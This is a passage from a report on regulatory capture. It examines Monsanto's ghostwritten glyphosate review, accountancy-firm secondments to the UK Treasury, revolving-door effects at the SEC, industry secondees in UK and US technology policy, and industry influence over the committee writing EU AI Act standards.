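Copying let the companies' errors into the draft and kept them there for more than a year. Weber and Burtscher-Schaden conclude that it also explains the disagreement with IARC, but the evidence does not establish this. The BfR reached the same verdict as the draft after re-examining the original studies, and said that this later review, not the draft, was the main basis for the EU's conclusion on cancer. Authorities in the United States, Canada, Japan and elsewhere agreed, but their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of agencies suggests because they used many of the same company studies.

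### The review that Monsanto helped to write

Monsanto also shaped the published literature that was supposed to supplement company tests. In 2000 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review by Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, which concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to people. In 2017 a lawsuit by people with non-Hodgkin lymphoma made internal Monsanto emails public. In one, an employee suggested saving money on another paper "by us doing the writing", with outside scientists editing it and adding their names. The employee recalled that the company had handled the 2000 review the same way.

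The journal retracted the review only in late 2025, after the researchers Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes complained. Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) reports that the editor, Martin van den Berg, objected mainly to Monsanto employees' apparent role as unnamed co-writers. He also criticised the review for relying on unpublished Monsanto studies for its conclusion about cancer when other studies existed. Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, says the acknowledgements adequately disclosed the company's help. The acknowledgements thanked Monsanto scientists for "scientific support" but did not say that any of them had drafted the text.

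By then the review had 614 citations in the Web of Science database, putting it among the 0.1% most cited papers on glyphosate. Kaurov and Oreskes found in *The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on the Fate of Glyphosate* (Undark, 2025) that public bodies including the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and Health New Zealand cited it without caveats even after 2017. The Canadian Forest Service had used it in 2011 to answer whether glyphosate causes cancer. According to *Glyphosate Once Again in Science Debate* (DTN, 2025), the US Environmental Protection Agency also used it in assessments to approve the herbicide.

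The 2000 review probably had little effect on the EU decision. EFSA counted it among about 700 references on toxicity to mammals, and only two of the reviews named in the Monsanto emails featured in the assessment. Both summarised company studies that officials already had in full. EFSA also said its experts knew of the links to industry from the papers themselves. That is only partly convincing for the 2000 review, because knowing that a company supplied data is different from knowing that its employees wrote the text.

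Kier and David Kirkland wrote the other review, published in 2013, and the Glyphosate Task Force paid them for it. Kier's judgements therefore reached EU officials both in a journal article and in the part of the application that the BfR copied without naming him. Taylor & Francis began investigating the 2013 review and a 2015 review led by Helmut Greim over ghostwriting claims, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026). Kirkland denies that anyone ghostwrote his paper. One of Greim's co-authors stands by theirs, which listed a Monsanto employee as an author.

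Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues oppose the retraction in *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, a 2026 editorial with 66 signatories. They point out that the editor identified no error in the science, that the omitted studies belonged to Monsanto's competitors, and that later reviews with access to those studies reached the same conclusion as the retracted paper. New York Medical College, where Williams worked, found no evidence that he had broken its rule against ghostwriting.

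The editorial's argument about accuracy is stronger than its argument about authorship. A ghostwritten review can be right, but readers who cannot see the underlying studies have to trust the people whose names are on it. The later reviews are also not fully independent support, because one of them is by Greim, who signed the editorial.

Access to the original studies therefore matters more than the number of reviews an agency has read. The Trump administration began dismantling the US Environmental Protection Agency's research office in July 2025, and Kaurov and Oreskes worry that the agency will now depend more on published papers. Borgert and colleagues answer that modern agencies do not rely on secondary reviews, but that is true only while an agency has enough specialists to read the originals.

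The emails are strong evidence of the intent that Carpenter and Moss require for capture. The House Science Committee Democrats' *Spinning Science and Silencing Scientists* (2018) described a long campaign by Monsanto to undermine IARC's findings. There is weaker evidence that the industry's efforts changed the EU's conclusion, which rested mainly on the company studies. Wagner's concept of information capture fits the German draft better, because the industry was the main source of both the data and the commentary, in quantities that made copying attractive. Weber and Burtscher-Schaden themselves suggest that officials may have lacked the time or skills to do otherwise.

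### Notice of studies and publication of data

More than a million people signed a European citizens' initiative in 2017 that called for a ban on glyphosate and for regulators to base approvals on studies commissioned by public authorities. The Commission rejected the ban and proposed a law on transparency instead. The resulting law, Regulation (EU) 2019/1381, has applied to new applications since 27 March 2021 and leaves companies responsible for paying for the studies.

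Companies must now notify EFSA of every study they commission to support an application, and so must the laboratories that carry out the studies. If a company leaves out a notified study without a good reason, its application is invalid, and applying again can mean a six-month delay. This makes it harder to run several studies and submit only the favourable ones. For renewals, companies must also describe the new studies they plan, so that EFSA can consult the public and comment on the design. Companies do not have to follow EFSA's advice.

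EFSA must publish the studies and data behind an application early in the process, except information it accepts as confidential. Before the law took effect, the EU's General Court had to overrule EFSA's refusal to release parts of the company cancer studies on glyphosate. In exceptional circumstances of serious controversy or conflicting results, the Commission can also ask EFSA to order studies to verify the evidence, at the EU's expense.

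These rules would have helped outsiders find the problem in the Nufarm study, since anyone with the tumour counts could have run a trend test. They would have done less about the copying, because they do not require the rapporteur to write its own evaluation.

By 2026 there was little evidence of the law's effect. Approvals can last up to 15 years, so few substances have gone through a full renewal under the new rules. The rules did not cover the glyphosate renewal because the companies had filed their dossier in 2020, before the rules applied. For that renewal, the EU separately shared the draft among France, Hungary, the Netherlands and Sweden, according to Agence Europe's *EFSA and ECHA launch a public consultation on scientific assessment*. More authorities checked the draft, but companies still supplied the central evidence.

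In July 2023 EFSA again found no critical areas of concern, though it listed data gaps, and the Commission then renewed glyphosate's approval for ten years. PAN Europe, which campaigns against pesticides, complained in *Outrage as EFSA again ‘greenlights’ glyphosate despite data gaps and outstanding issues* that EU and national agencies still based their assessments mainly on industry studies.

### How the US drug regulator uses company trials

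The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also relies on tests that companies run and pay for, but it gets involved earlier. A company must submit its plans before it tries a new drug on people, and the FDA can stop a trial that is unsafe or, in the later phases, clearly badly designed. For the main trials and for cancer studies in animals, the company can ask for a "special protocol assessment", in which the agency reviews the design and the planned statistical analysis and can agree to them in writing. Once they have agreed, the company cannot easily switch to a more favourable analysis when it sees the results.

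When the company applies for approval, it submits the data for each patient in a standard format. FDA statisticians rerun the main analyses, try other methods and look for results that depend on a few patients or on how the company handled missing data. They also analyse tumour counts from animal studies. Inspectors visit some of the trial sites to compare the data with the original records.

If the BfR had worked this way, the trend in the Nufarm study would have appeared in the first draft. The agency might still have judged the tumours to be accidental, but it would have had to explain why before the public consultation instead of after IARC's classification. The EU authorities already had the raw data and the power to refuse approval, so they could have done the calculation without a new law.

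Re-analysing company data makes the FDA less dependent on the industry's interpretation, but it cannot recover side effects that nobody recorded or correct for patients the company chose not to enrol. It also requires a large staff of statisticians and doctors. Fees from drug companies pay for much of the FDA's drug review work, including part of the cost of this staff.

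## Accountants on loan to the Treasury, and technology staff in the UK's AI department

The FDA can re-analyse drug companies' trials because it employs its own statisticians and doctors. The UK Treasury does not employ a specialist in every part of tax law, so for some projects it borrows specialists from the accountancy firms that advise taxpayers. The Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) routinely lend staff to government. More recently, think tanks and technology companies have lent staff to the department that made the UK's AI policy.

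Seconded staff work under the host's managers, often while their usual employer pays them. Bill Dodwell, Deloitte's head of tax policy, told MPs in January 2013 that his firm charged no fee for a secondment to the Office of Tax Simplification, a small government unit, according to Tax Journal's *Treasury and HMRC ask tax professionals to provide technical support*.

Treasury secondees work alongside the officials who write tax law, so they can see drafts, rejected options and the points that worry officials. In June 2013 the UK Government told MPs that each secondee signs a three-way agreement with the Treasury and the permanent employer. Secondees must not disclose confidential information, except in limited circumstances, and must tell managers at once about any potential conflict of interest. A breach can lead to disciplinary action and sometimes to civil or criminal proceedings. The agreement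 protects confidential information, but secondees return to their firms knowing how a law works and why officials wrote it that way, and the firms can sell that knowledge.

### The patent box

The government introduced the patent box in April 2013 to encourage innovation. It lets companies pay 10% tax on profits they attribute to patents, instead of the current main corporation tax rate of 25%. A company with £100 million of profit would normally pay £25 million. If it attributes £40 million of the profit to patents, it pays £19 million, and if it attributes £50 million, it pays £17.5 million. Companies therefore have good reason to pay for advice on how to divide up their profits and expenses.

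Jonathan Bridges, a KPMG tax adviser, spent a year at the Treasury working on policies that included tax and innovation. His Tax Journal biography dates his close involvement with the patent box to 2009. On 31 January 2013 the heads of tax at the Big Four appeared before the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee (PAC), which scrutinises public spending. Its chair, Margaret Hodge, told them that a KPMG employee had been the Treasury's lead policy adviser on the patent box and now belonged to a KPMG team doing patent-box work. She called him a poacher who had turned gamekeeper and then gone back to poaching. *Top accountancy firms accused of exploiting tax laws they helped to draft* (Wright, 2013) reported that KPMG had also named him in a sales brochure on how clients could use the law to cut their tax.

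Jane McCormick, KPMG's head of tax, replied that secondees give technical advice and do not set legislation. She argued that Parliament had created the patent box to attract business and that KPMG was helping clients use it for that purpose. She said secondees returned with a good grasp of what Parliament intended, which helped clients comply. Bridges denied looking for loopholes for clients, according to International Tax Review's *KPMG Treasury secondee behind UK patent box hits back at PAC criticisms*.

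KPMG had a good answer to the charge of avoidance, because a company that claims a tax break offered by Parliament is doing what Parliament expected. Hodge did not identify any loophole that Bridges had left in the law. The tax break was also a political choice. Labour ministers announced it in 2009, and the coalition government that followed kept it.

The complaint about unequal access is harder to answer. KPMG could advertise that its adviser had worked on the law, an advantage most of its competitors lacked. McCormick said that getting to the lower rate was "quite complicated" and that businesses needed a lot of support. A firm that earns fees by helping clients with complicated rules has little reason to press for a simpler one, although nobody has shown that Bridges made this rule more complicated than necessary.

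Brooks reports in *Tax, Lies and Videotape*, a 2013 investigation by the magazine Private Eye and the BBC, that the German government called the UK's patent box tax break unfair competition. The UK then negotiated changes with other G20 and OECD countries. *Patent Box substantial activities*, a 2015 consultation document from HMRC, the UK tax authority, records that officials held informal talks with businesses during the negotiations so that the British position would reflect companies' "experience and priorities". Since 2016 the tax break has depended on where a company does the research behind a patent.

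TaxWatch's *MPs ask tough questions about closing the tax gap* (2026) puts the cost of the patent box at £2.4 billion, with more than 40% going to five companies and over a quarter to the drug maker GSK. Most claimants in surveys TaxWatch analysed said it had not stimulated any new innovation. The policy seems to have been a bad deal for the public, but ministers who wanted to attract large companies could have adopted it without KPMG's help.

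### A technique that outsiders did not know about

Brooks found stronger evidence in the tax rules on "controlled foreign companies", which allow the UK to tax profits that British multinationals move into subsidiaries in tax havens. The coalition relaxed these rules so that interest an offshore finance company earned from the group's overseas businesses would be taxed at no more than a quarter of the main UK rate, or about 5% from 2015.

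KPMG lent the Treasury a senior manager from 2010 to 2012 to manage the changes to these rules. After the manager returned to KPMG, Brooks phoned him, posing as an independent tax consultant, and the manager confirmed that British companies could use the new rules to reduce their UK tax.

Suppose a British group borrows £100 million at 5% and puts the money into its own finance company in a tax haven, which lends it at 5% to the group's German business. The group deducts the £5 million of interest it pays its bank from its UK profits, which saves £1 million at a 20% tax rate. It pays only £250,000 in UK tax on the £5 million that the finance company receives from Germany. The group gains £750,000 without earning anything extra, and the German business also deducts its interest from its German profits. One of the manager's colleagues at KPMG described the result as a tax rate of roughly minus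 15%.

The manager told Brooks that the arrangement was fine, "whilst the policy won't specifically say it", and confirmed that the law's drafters had envisaged it. When Private Eye asked HMRC about such arrangements in July 2013, HMRC replied that it had published no guidance on them, and it had to be pressed before it accepted that they worked.

The call shows that a secondee took back knowledge that the public did not have. But PwC staff also knew the technique, and the manager said HMRC discussed the anti-avoidance rules with all four firms, so banning secondments would have removed only part of the advantage.

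### The committee's proposal and the government's reply

The PAC published its report on 26 April 2013. According to UK Parliament's *HMRC weak in efforts dealing with tax avoidance* (2013), the four firms had 250 specialists in transfer pricing, the prices that companies in the same group charge one another, while HMRC had only 65. Hodge called the secondments "a ridiculous conflict of interest" and said a code of conduct for tax advisers should ban them.

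The committee's formal recommendation was milder. It asked the Treasury to write a code for managing conflicts of interest when a firm advises government on a tax law and then advises clients in related areas. Firms that broke the code could lose access to public contracts. By Brooks's figures, the four firms earned about £1.85 billion a year from tax planning and £490 million from government contracts, so losing the contracts would have hurt them but left most of this income untouched.

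A Treasury spokesperson called the idea that government should not work with business "totally absurd", according to Tax Journal's *PAC’s analysis ‘bears almost no resemblance to reality’*. Jim Harra, HMRC's director-general of business tax, said there were very few secondees and senior officials closely directed them, but conceded that "they do go back out with some expertise". PwC and Deloitte both said their people did not decide or drive policy.

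The distinction between technical advice and writing the law did not reassure the committee. It pointed out that few MPs are tax experts, so Parliament relies on the technical advice of people like the secondees. Brooks reports that the Labour opposition got its own tax advice, including briefings for debates, from PwC. MPs who wanted to challenge a tax law were therefore relying on the same small group of firms.

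In June 2013 the government rejected the code of conduct, saying the three-way agreement was an adequate safeguard. It also said that HMRC would recruit 15 more transfer-pricing specialists. The extra staff made HMRC less dependent on outside help, but with 80 specialists it still had less than a third as many as the firms.

The Treasury continued to take staff on secondment, with three people each from Deloitte and PwC and one each from KPMG and EY between 2012 and 2014, according to Taxation's *Treasury figures cast doubt on PAC claims* (2015). The magazine thought these small numbers cast doubt on the claim of undue influence. But the number of secondees is a poor measure of influence, because one lead adviser on a tax break can matter more than several people in minor roles.

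Many tax professionals thought the MPs had been unfair to people who were trying to help. Members of the Chartered Institute of Taxation gave about 30,000 hours to its work in 2012, much of it spent improving legislation and tax administration with HMRC. Mike Truman, the editor of Taxation, suggested that advisers would gladly turn to better-paid work if the government did not want their help. The Treasury would then have to hire many more specialists or write worse laws.

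### Confidential tax plans in Australia

Peter Collins, an international tax partner at PwC Australia, signed confidentiality agreements while advising the Australian Treasury on planned laws against tax avoidance by multinationals. He nevertheless passed the plans to colleagues, and PwC used them to offer multinational clients ways around the new rules.

The affair became public in 2023, years after the leaks, when the regulator of tax agents disclosed that it had cancelled Collins's registration. PwC Australia's chief executive then stepped down, and the firm sold its government consulting business for one Australian dollar.

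Collins consulted for the Treasury while employed by PwC and did not work under officials, so his case is weak evidence about secondments. He also broke a clear rule, whereas nobody showed that KPMG's secondees had disclosed anything confidential. A confidentiality agreement gave the authorities grounds to punish Collins, but it did not stop him or help them catch him quickly.

### Former auditors at the US Securities and Exchange Commission

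The effect of a secondment on a tax law is difficult to measure because nobody knows what the law would have looked like without the secondee. Company accounts offer a better test, since some errors come to light later. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reviews the financial statements of listed companies, and many of its reviewers are accountants who used to work for the Big Four, which audit most of those companies.

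In *Conflicted Regulators*, Kubic, Toynbee and Silva used freedom-of-information requests to collect the career histories of more than 250 SEC accountants, and studied over 19,000 reviews. They counted a reviewer as "connected" when the reviewer's former firm had audited the company under review. They then looked at financial statements known to contain an error because the company later had to correct them.

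McCombs School of Business' *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*, a summary of the published study, reports that review teams with no connected member flagged the error 32% of the time, compared with 16% to 19% for teams with one. An earlier version of the study put the difference at about 30%, less than these figures imply, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. Connected reviewers also asked fewer questions and accepted companies' answers more readily.

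Sara Toynbee suspects that the leniency is unconscious, which fits Kwak's idea of cultural capture. The reviewers were judging the accounts of their former firm's client, not the firm's audit. A general lack of skill among former Big Four staff would not explain the result, because a poor reviewer would miss errors at other firms' clients as well.

The effect was strongest in a reviewer's first three to five years at the SEC and then began to fade. It was weaker among people who had done other work between the accountancy firm and the SEC. The study could count only errors that somebody eventually found, so it cannot show how connected reviewers handled undiscovered ones.

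### Former inspectors at audit firms

Movement from regulators to industry may also do some good. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the firms that audit listed American companies. Several large firms hired its staff after poor inspection results in the early 2010s. According to George Mason University's *Do former regulators improve the quality of audits?*, Steve Maex, Jagan Krishnan and Jayanthi Krishnan found that clients of the firms that hired former inspectors had to correct their accounts less often afterwards. Among clients more likely to misstate their accounts, several other measures of audit quality also improved. Practitioners told the researchers that inspectors see many firms' methods and learn what works.

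Firms that had just received bad inspection reports had other reasons to improve, so the new staff may not have caused all of the improvement. In one serious abuse, former inspectors working at KPMG tipped off the firm about the board's inspection plans.

These findings are compatible with the SEC results. An audit firm that learns what inspectors look for will mostly do better audits, which is what the inspectors want. A tax adviser who learns how officials think can help clients obey the law, but can also help them pay less tax than the Treasury expected.

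### What the studies imply about loans

Both studies followed people who had changed employers, whereas secondees will return to a firm that decides their pay and promotion. The secondments described here lasted four months to two years, well within the period when the SEC reviewers were most lenient. It is reasonable to expect secondees to be at least as lenient as new recruits doing the same job, but neither study tested this.

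Supervision could reduce the difference. The Treasury knows which firm a secondee comes from and can have a senior official check the work, whereas the SEC let reviewers work on their former firms' clients after a year.

A hire can also amount to a loan if the person later returns to their old employer. According to the McCombs School of Business, some US Treasury staff who came from Big Four firms helped draft tax regulations that benefited their former clients, then returned to the firms with promotions and higher pay. Permanent hires at the UK and US AI institutes are more like the SEC reviewers, unless they too return to the companies they left.

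### Technology staff in the UK's AI department

From 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) made the UK's AI policy. *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute*, an investigation by the news site openDemocracy, found that two policy and research institutes and a technology company had placed staff there.

The Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank and consultancy, paid for one of its senior policy advisers, Tom Westgarth, to work at DSIT for 11 months from November 2024. Westgarth wrote on LinkedIn that he had advised on delivering the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme for expanding the use of AI. The institute told openDemocracy that the secondment was public knowledge because Westgarth had announced it at the time.

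Laura Gilbert ran a data science team in the prime minister's office and founded the government's in-house AI unit. She left in January 2025, then returned on secondment for four months. openDemocracy reported that the Tony Blair Institute had hired her and sent her back to her old job. Gilbert said she had come from the Ellison Institute of Technology to hand her team over to an interim replacement. Her OpenUK biography lists a post at the Ellison Institute, with one day a week on secondment to the Tony Blair Institute and another to the government. Larry Ellison, who founded the software company Oracle, also founded the Ellison Institute and is a major funder of the Tony Blair Institute.

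Faculty, a British AI company, lent an employee to Peter Kyle, then Labour's shadow technology secretary, for one day a week over two months during the 2024 election campaign. Labour declared this as a donation worth £36,000, or around £600 an hour, which is closer to a consultant's fee than a salary. After the election Kyle took charge of DSIT, and in October 2024 Faculty sent the department a mid-level employee for four months. Faculty has since won its two largest public contracts, worth £6 million and £4.5 million, both from other departments. openDemocracy did not show that the secondments helped Faculty win them.

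Meta instead gave $1 million for fellowships run by the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI. The fellows spend a year in government building open-source tools for uses such as road repairs and national security, according to Horton (2026) in *Government deepens private sector tech push with AI partnerships*. The fellows Horton names came from universities and the Turing Institute, so they have no job at Meta to return to. Meta has gained goodwill and contacts, but less inside knowledge than KPMG did.

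A government spokesperson said "We make no apologies" for bringing in expertise from industry and universities, and that the usual ethics rules apply to secondees. Jim Killock of the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, called the placements one more sign that the government was doing what big technology companies wanted. The government had openly chosen to promote AI, so it is hard to tell whether the secondees changed its policy or sped it up. Officials may have heard fewer arguments for a different policy, because groups such as Killock's could not afford to lend staff for a year.

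Dods Political Intelligence's *Kanishka Narayan* describes the department's abolition in 2026 and a warning from the Institute for Government, a think tank, that the change risked losing expertise. If expertise is lost, officials will have more reason to borrow staff.

### The US Tech Force

The US government has set up a larger scheme and allowed participants to keep a financial stake in their employers. The Tech Force recruits engineers for temporary jobs in federal agencies, some of them on one or two years' unpaid leave from technology companies. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which runs the scheme, lists Elon Musk's AI company xAI, Uber, Workday and Zoom among the partner companies. The Trump administration created part of the shortage itself, having pushed more than 20,000 technologists out of government the year before, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for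 government to hire technologists* (2026).

Federal law bars outsiders from topping up an official's salary. This was a problem for recruiting from technology companies, which pay staff partly in restricted stock units that become shares only after employees have stayed for a set time. In March 2026 an opinion from the Department of Justice (2026) cleared the way for Tech Force staff to keep units that had not yet become shares. The OPM had called the issue "an existential challenge", since almost anyone it wanted to recruit would have such units. Ethics specialists told Nextgov/FCW that they were sceptical.

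A secondee from KPMG had a job to return to, but a Tech Force engineer can also gain while in government if their company's share price rises. An engineer holding units worth $200,000 would gain $20,000 from a 10% rise.

The scheme had about 500 engineers in November 2026, roughly half its initial goal, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). In August the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW) had asked for an investigation of OPM director Scott Kupor because he had a financial interest in a partner company he was promoting (*IG must investigate OPM Director Scott Kupor’s potential financial conflicts of interest*).

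The senders have different interests in the governments they help.

| Sender | Does the host regulate it? | Does it sell to government? | Does it fund policy work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tony Blair Institute | No | Yes, as a consultant to governments | Yes, including Westgarth's posting |
| Ellison Institute | No | Not directly, but Oracle does | Yes, through a programme on AI for government |
| Faculty | Not specifically as an AI company | Yes | It gave staff time to Kyle before the election |
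| Meta | Yes, through online safety law that DSIT oversaw | Its income is mostly from advertising | It funded fellows who build tools |
| Tech Force companies | Depends on the agency | Several do, including Workday | The scheme supplies engineers, not policy advisers |

### Recusal, cooling-off periods and registers

Recusal keeps officials out of decisions in which they have a conflict of interest. US law already bars federal employees from decisions that would directly affect their own finances, and Kupor promised that the Tech Force would keep company staff out of procurement decisions, according to Fortune (2026). These rules work best for obvious conflicts, such as a contract with an engineer's own employer. They would do little about the leniency at the SEC, because reviewers there probably did not notice it and had no financial stake in the result.

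The SEC seems to apply a one-year cooling-off period, which keeps people away from their former employer's affairs. Reviewers' chance of working on a company that their old firm audited was 3% in their first year and 25% in their second. Four firms audit most listed companies, so 25% is about what random assignment would produce. The protection apparently ends while the effect is still near its strongest.

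The study suggests a longer ban, and its findings support one. Toynbee notes that limited staff could make a fixed cut-off difficult. But a reviewer from one of the Big Four could still check the clients of the other three, so the SEC might manage a longer ban by assigning reviewers more carefully.

UK rules on leaving government service focus on officials who take outside jobs and then lobby former colleagues. openDemocracy describes Gilbert's return as a potential loophole, because someone who comes back on secondment need not lobby from outside. The Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the government on ethics, surveyed 63 regulators for a 2016 report and found that fewer than a third had a policy on staff moving into the industry they regulated, and even fewer had one on hiring from it.

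The Treasury's agreement, as the government described it to MPs, has no cooling-off period for secondees who return to their firms. Barring them for a year or two from advising clients on a law they had worked on would have kept Bridges off KPMG's patent-box team at first. It would also have made firms less willing to lend their best people, since much of the benefit to a firm is what they bring back. Maex suggests the SEC's Professional Accounting Fellows programme as a model, because it takes experienced accountants for a limited period under fixed conditions.

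Published registers of secondees would cost little, but the public still often learns about postings by accident. The Treasury disclosed its numbers in 2015 in response to a freedom-of-information request. The Institute for Government struggled to gauge even how many researchers departments had taken on secondment, because data were lacking. The government declined to tell openDemocracy what Faculty's employee had worked on at DSIT. A register listing each secondee's employer, dates and subject would let outsiders compare the secondee's work with what the employer later sold, as Hodge did with KPMG's brochure.

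## Who writes the technical rules for AI in Europe and the United States

Nobody publishes a register of the people who write the technical rules for the European Union's AI Act. Companies can show that they comply with the Act, in force since August 2024, by following European standards, which two private bodies are writing in closed meetings. For the most capable general-purpose models, the EU asked independent experts to draft the rules instead. The United States has no comparable law, so companies there try to influence individual agencies, Congress and public debate.

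### How a European standard gains legal effect

The Act's heaviest duties fall on providers of "high-risk" systems, used in areas such as hiring, education and critical infrastructure. Among other things, providers must manage risks, use suitable data and let people oversee the system. The Act states these duties in general terms, as EU product laws have done since 1985. Legislators set "essential requirements" and leave the technical detail to harmonised standards.

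In 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, to write the EU's technical standards for AI. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the text. Anyone may comment on a finished draft through a national body, and the national bodies then vote on it. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, in a February 2026 reply that it assesses each finished standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

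Once the Commission has cited a standard, a provider that follows it has a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities must treat its system as meeting the requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence that it does not. Unlike the API standards in US drilling rules, a harmonised standard is optional. But a provider that proves compliance in another way has to defend its own reading of a vague law, so most will probably follow the standard.

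Providers of most high-risk systems check their own compliance. Providers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, may do the same if they have fully applied the harmonised standards, but otherwise an outside body must carry out the check.

### From Article 9 to a standard on risk management

Article 9 of the Act requires a company that sells software for ranking job applicants to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate and reduce them, and test the system against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance. The remaining risk must be "acceptable". If the software shortlists 20% of men and 16% of equally qualified women, Article 9 does not specify whether that gap of four percentage points is acceptable. JTC 21 has to supply the detail in its draft standard on AI risk management, prEN 18228.

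The committee's remit includes considering the adoption of international standards from ISO and IEC, the global counterparts of CEN and CENELEC, according to iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21*. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, but ISO's general definition is the effect of uncertainty on objectives, usually those of the organisation using the standard. Under ISO's definition, the software company could count the sales it might lose by fixing the gap as a risk, and weigh them against the harm to women.

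An expert who sat on both the international and the European committee said the ISO definition would have let companies "balance off profit against human rights", and that nobody on the international committee had challenged it until JTC 21 needed it for a law. The expert's account appears in *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying.

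The dispute was most intense over the related requirement in Article 17 that providers have a quality management system. The expert said American technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to use an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard and was also JTC 21's editor for the subject. The Commission ruled the standard unsuitable because its concept of risk and its purpose differed from the Act's. JTC 21 then agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where necessary.

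Dependence on industry did less harm here than with offshore drilling, because Commission officials read the standard closely and could refuse it. Seven of them attend JTC 21 as non-voting observers. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope of the standards and how they fitted together. The Commission had used the consultancy EY to assess earlier standards, but EY also has staff on JTC 21, and the Commission decided to assess the AI standards itself.

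A correct definition of risk does not resolve the four-point gap. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21 at the time of the investigation, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards tend to prescribe a process, which makes it harder to enforce an outcome. A process standard might require the company to choose a measure of fairness, set a limit, run the test and record the result. The company would then decide how much discrimination was acceptable, much as oil companies judged their own risks under RP 75. Officials would have grounds to object, because the Commission's checklist requires a standard to leave no room for arbitrary choices.

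A fixed number would be easier to enforce, but choosing it is a political decision. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), who has long taken part in standard-setting, accepts that standards are useful for technical detail but objects to leaving decisions about fundamental rights to private organisations. Earlier harmonised standards dealt mainly with product safety, such as the flammability of toys.

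### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the committee's members, and the committee's secretariat did not answer Corporate Europe Observatory's request for one. The observatory therefore searched LinkedIn for people who described themselves as members, or whom other members described that way, and added a few from conference pages and similar sources. It found 143 people.

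| Affiliation | People found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Other | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55% of the committee. More than half the company representatives worked for European firms and nearly a quarter for American ones. Most firms had one representative, but Microsoft and IBM had four each.

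The count is incomplete, because the Commission told the group that more than 200 experts were involved. If there were exactly 200, the combined share of companies and consultancies would be between 39% and 68%, depending on how many of the missing 57 came from one. The sample is good evidence that industry is the largest group, but it is not enough to establish whether it has a majority.

The European Commission has given conflicting accounts of the membership. In written answers to the group, the Commission (2025) acknowledged that industry was still the majority and called this a functional feature of highly technical standards. A year later it told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half, citing a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group launched in March 2025. It gave no response rate. Both claims could be correct if many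 consultants answered as independents. Reclassifying the 24 consultants in the LinkedIn sample as independents would cut industry's share from 55% to 38%.

Consultants do not have to disclose their clients, so outsiders cannot establish who they work for. The Commission cannot easily find out either. It told the Ombudsman that the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, not who employs them.

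Headcounts are also a poor measure of who does the work. An official on one national AI committee estimated that about twenty people followed the subject closely and at most five wrote the standards. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. A delegation leader must present the position agreed at home, but can influence the discussion that produces it.

### The cost of a seat

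National delegations control the votes, and a company can join the standards body of every country where it has a branch. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, saw an expert from one country defend a comment by an expert from another when both worked for the same company. Another expert described an apparent consensus among people from seven countries who turned out to have the same line manager.

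EU law guarantees four organisations, representing small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers, a place but no vote. Members of the committee usually pay their own travel costs. One expert from a non-profit needed nine months to get access to documents. White and Larsson (2025), in *Standards development for the EU AI Act*, blame opportunity costs and past habits for civil society's low involvement, and argue that academics should take part much more.

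The EU helps pay for consumer groups and trade unions to take part in standard-setting. It gives an average of €1.37 million a year to the consumers' organisation, ANEC, and €366,000 to the ETUC, but the money covers standards on all subjects, including AI. The Commission reports that EU funding mostly offsets their costs, although they still struggle to contribute to international standards. This affects AI because more than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing in late 2024 closely resembled ISO and IEC texts.

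Outsiders have nevertheless gained influential positions. The small-business organisation leads the working group responsible for the risk management standard, and ANEC has experts in every working group. This is better access than public-interest groups had to the EPA before it proposed its air-toxics rules. The outsiders' influence on the standards comes from drafting, however, because the national delegations decide the final vote.

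### Closed meetings and the Ombudsman

In response to criticism, CEN and CENELEC said they had done more to inform the public about AI standards than about other standards. The Commission attached their response to its own. The two bodies cited a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter on inclusiveness, edited by the ETUC, with about 500 subscribers. They also noted that every draft goes through a public enquiry. Their rules do not allow working documents to be shared outside the participating organisations.

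Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025, asking the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients and publish the minutes, as it does for its own expert groups. The Commission answered that the conflict-of-interest rules for expert groups would exclude AI companies and deprive the committee of expertise it needed. That is a reasonable objection to banning people with conflicts of interest, but a weak objection to disclosing their affiliations and clients.

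In 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that the public interest required access to finished harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. In a 2026 letter to the Commission's president, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho noted that the court had not decided whether this extended to minutes and lists of participants. The Commission argued that it did not, because a draft has no legal effect.

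The case ended on 25 November 2026, and the record published with the European Commission's (2026) reply gives the outcome as no maladministration. Two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported that Anjinho had nevertheless asked the Commission for more openness. The request came after most of the drafting meetings.

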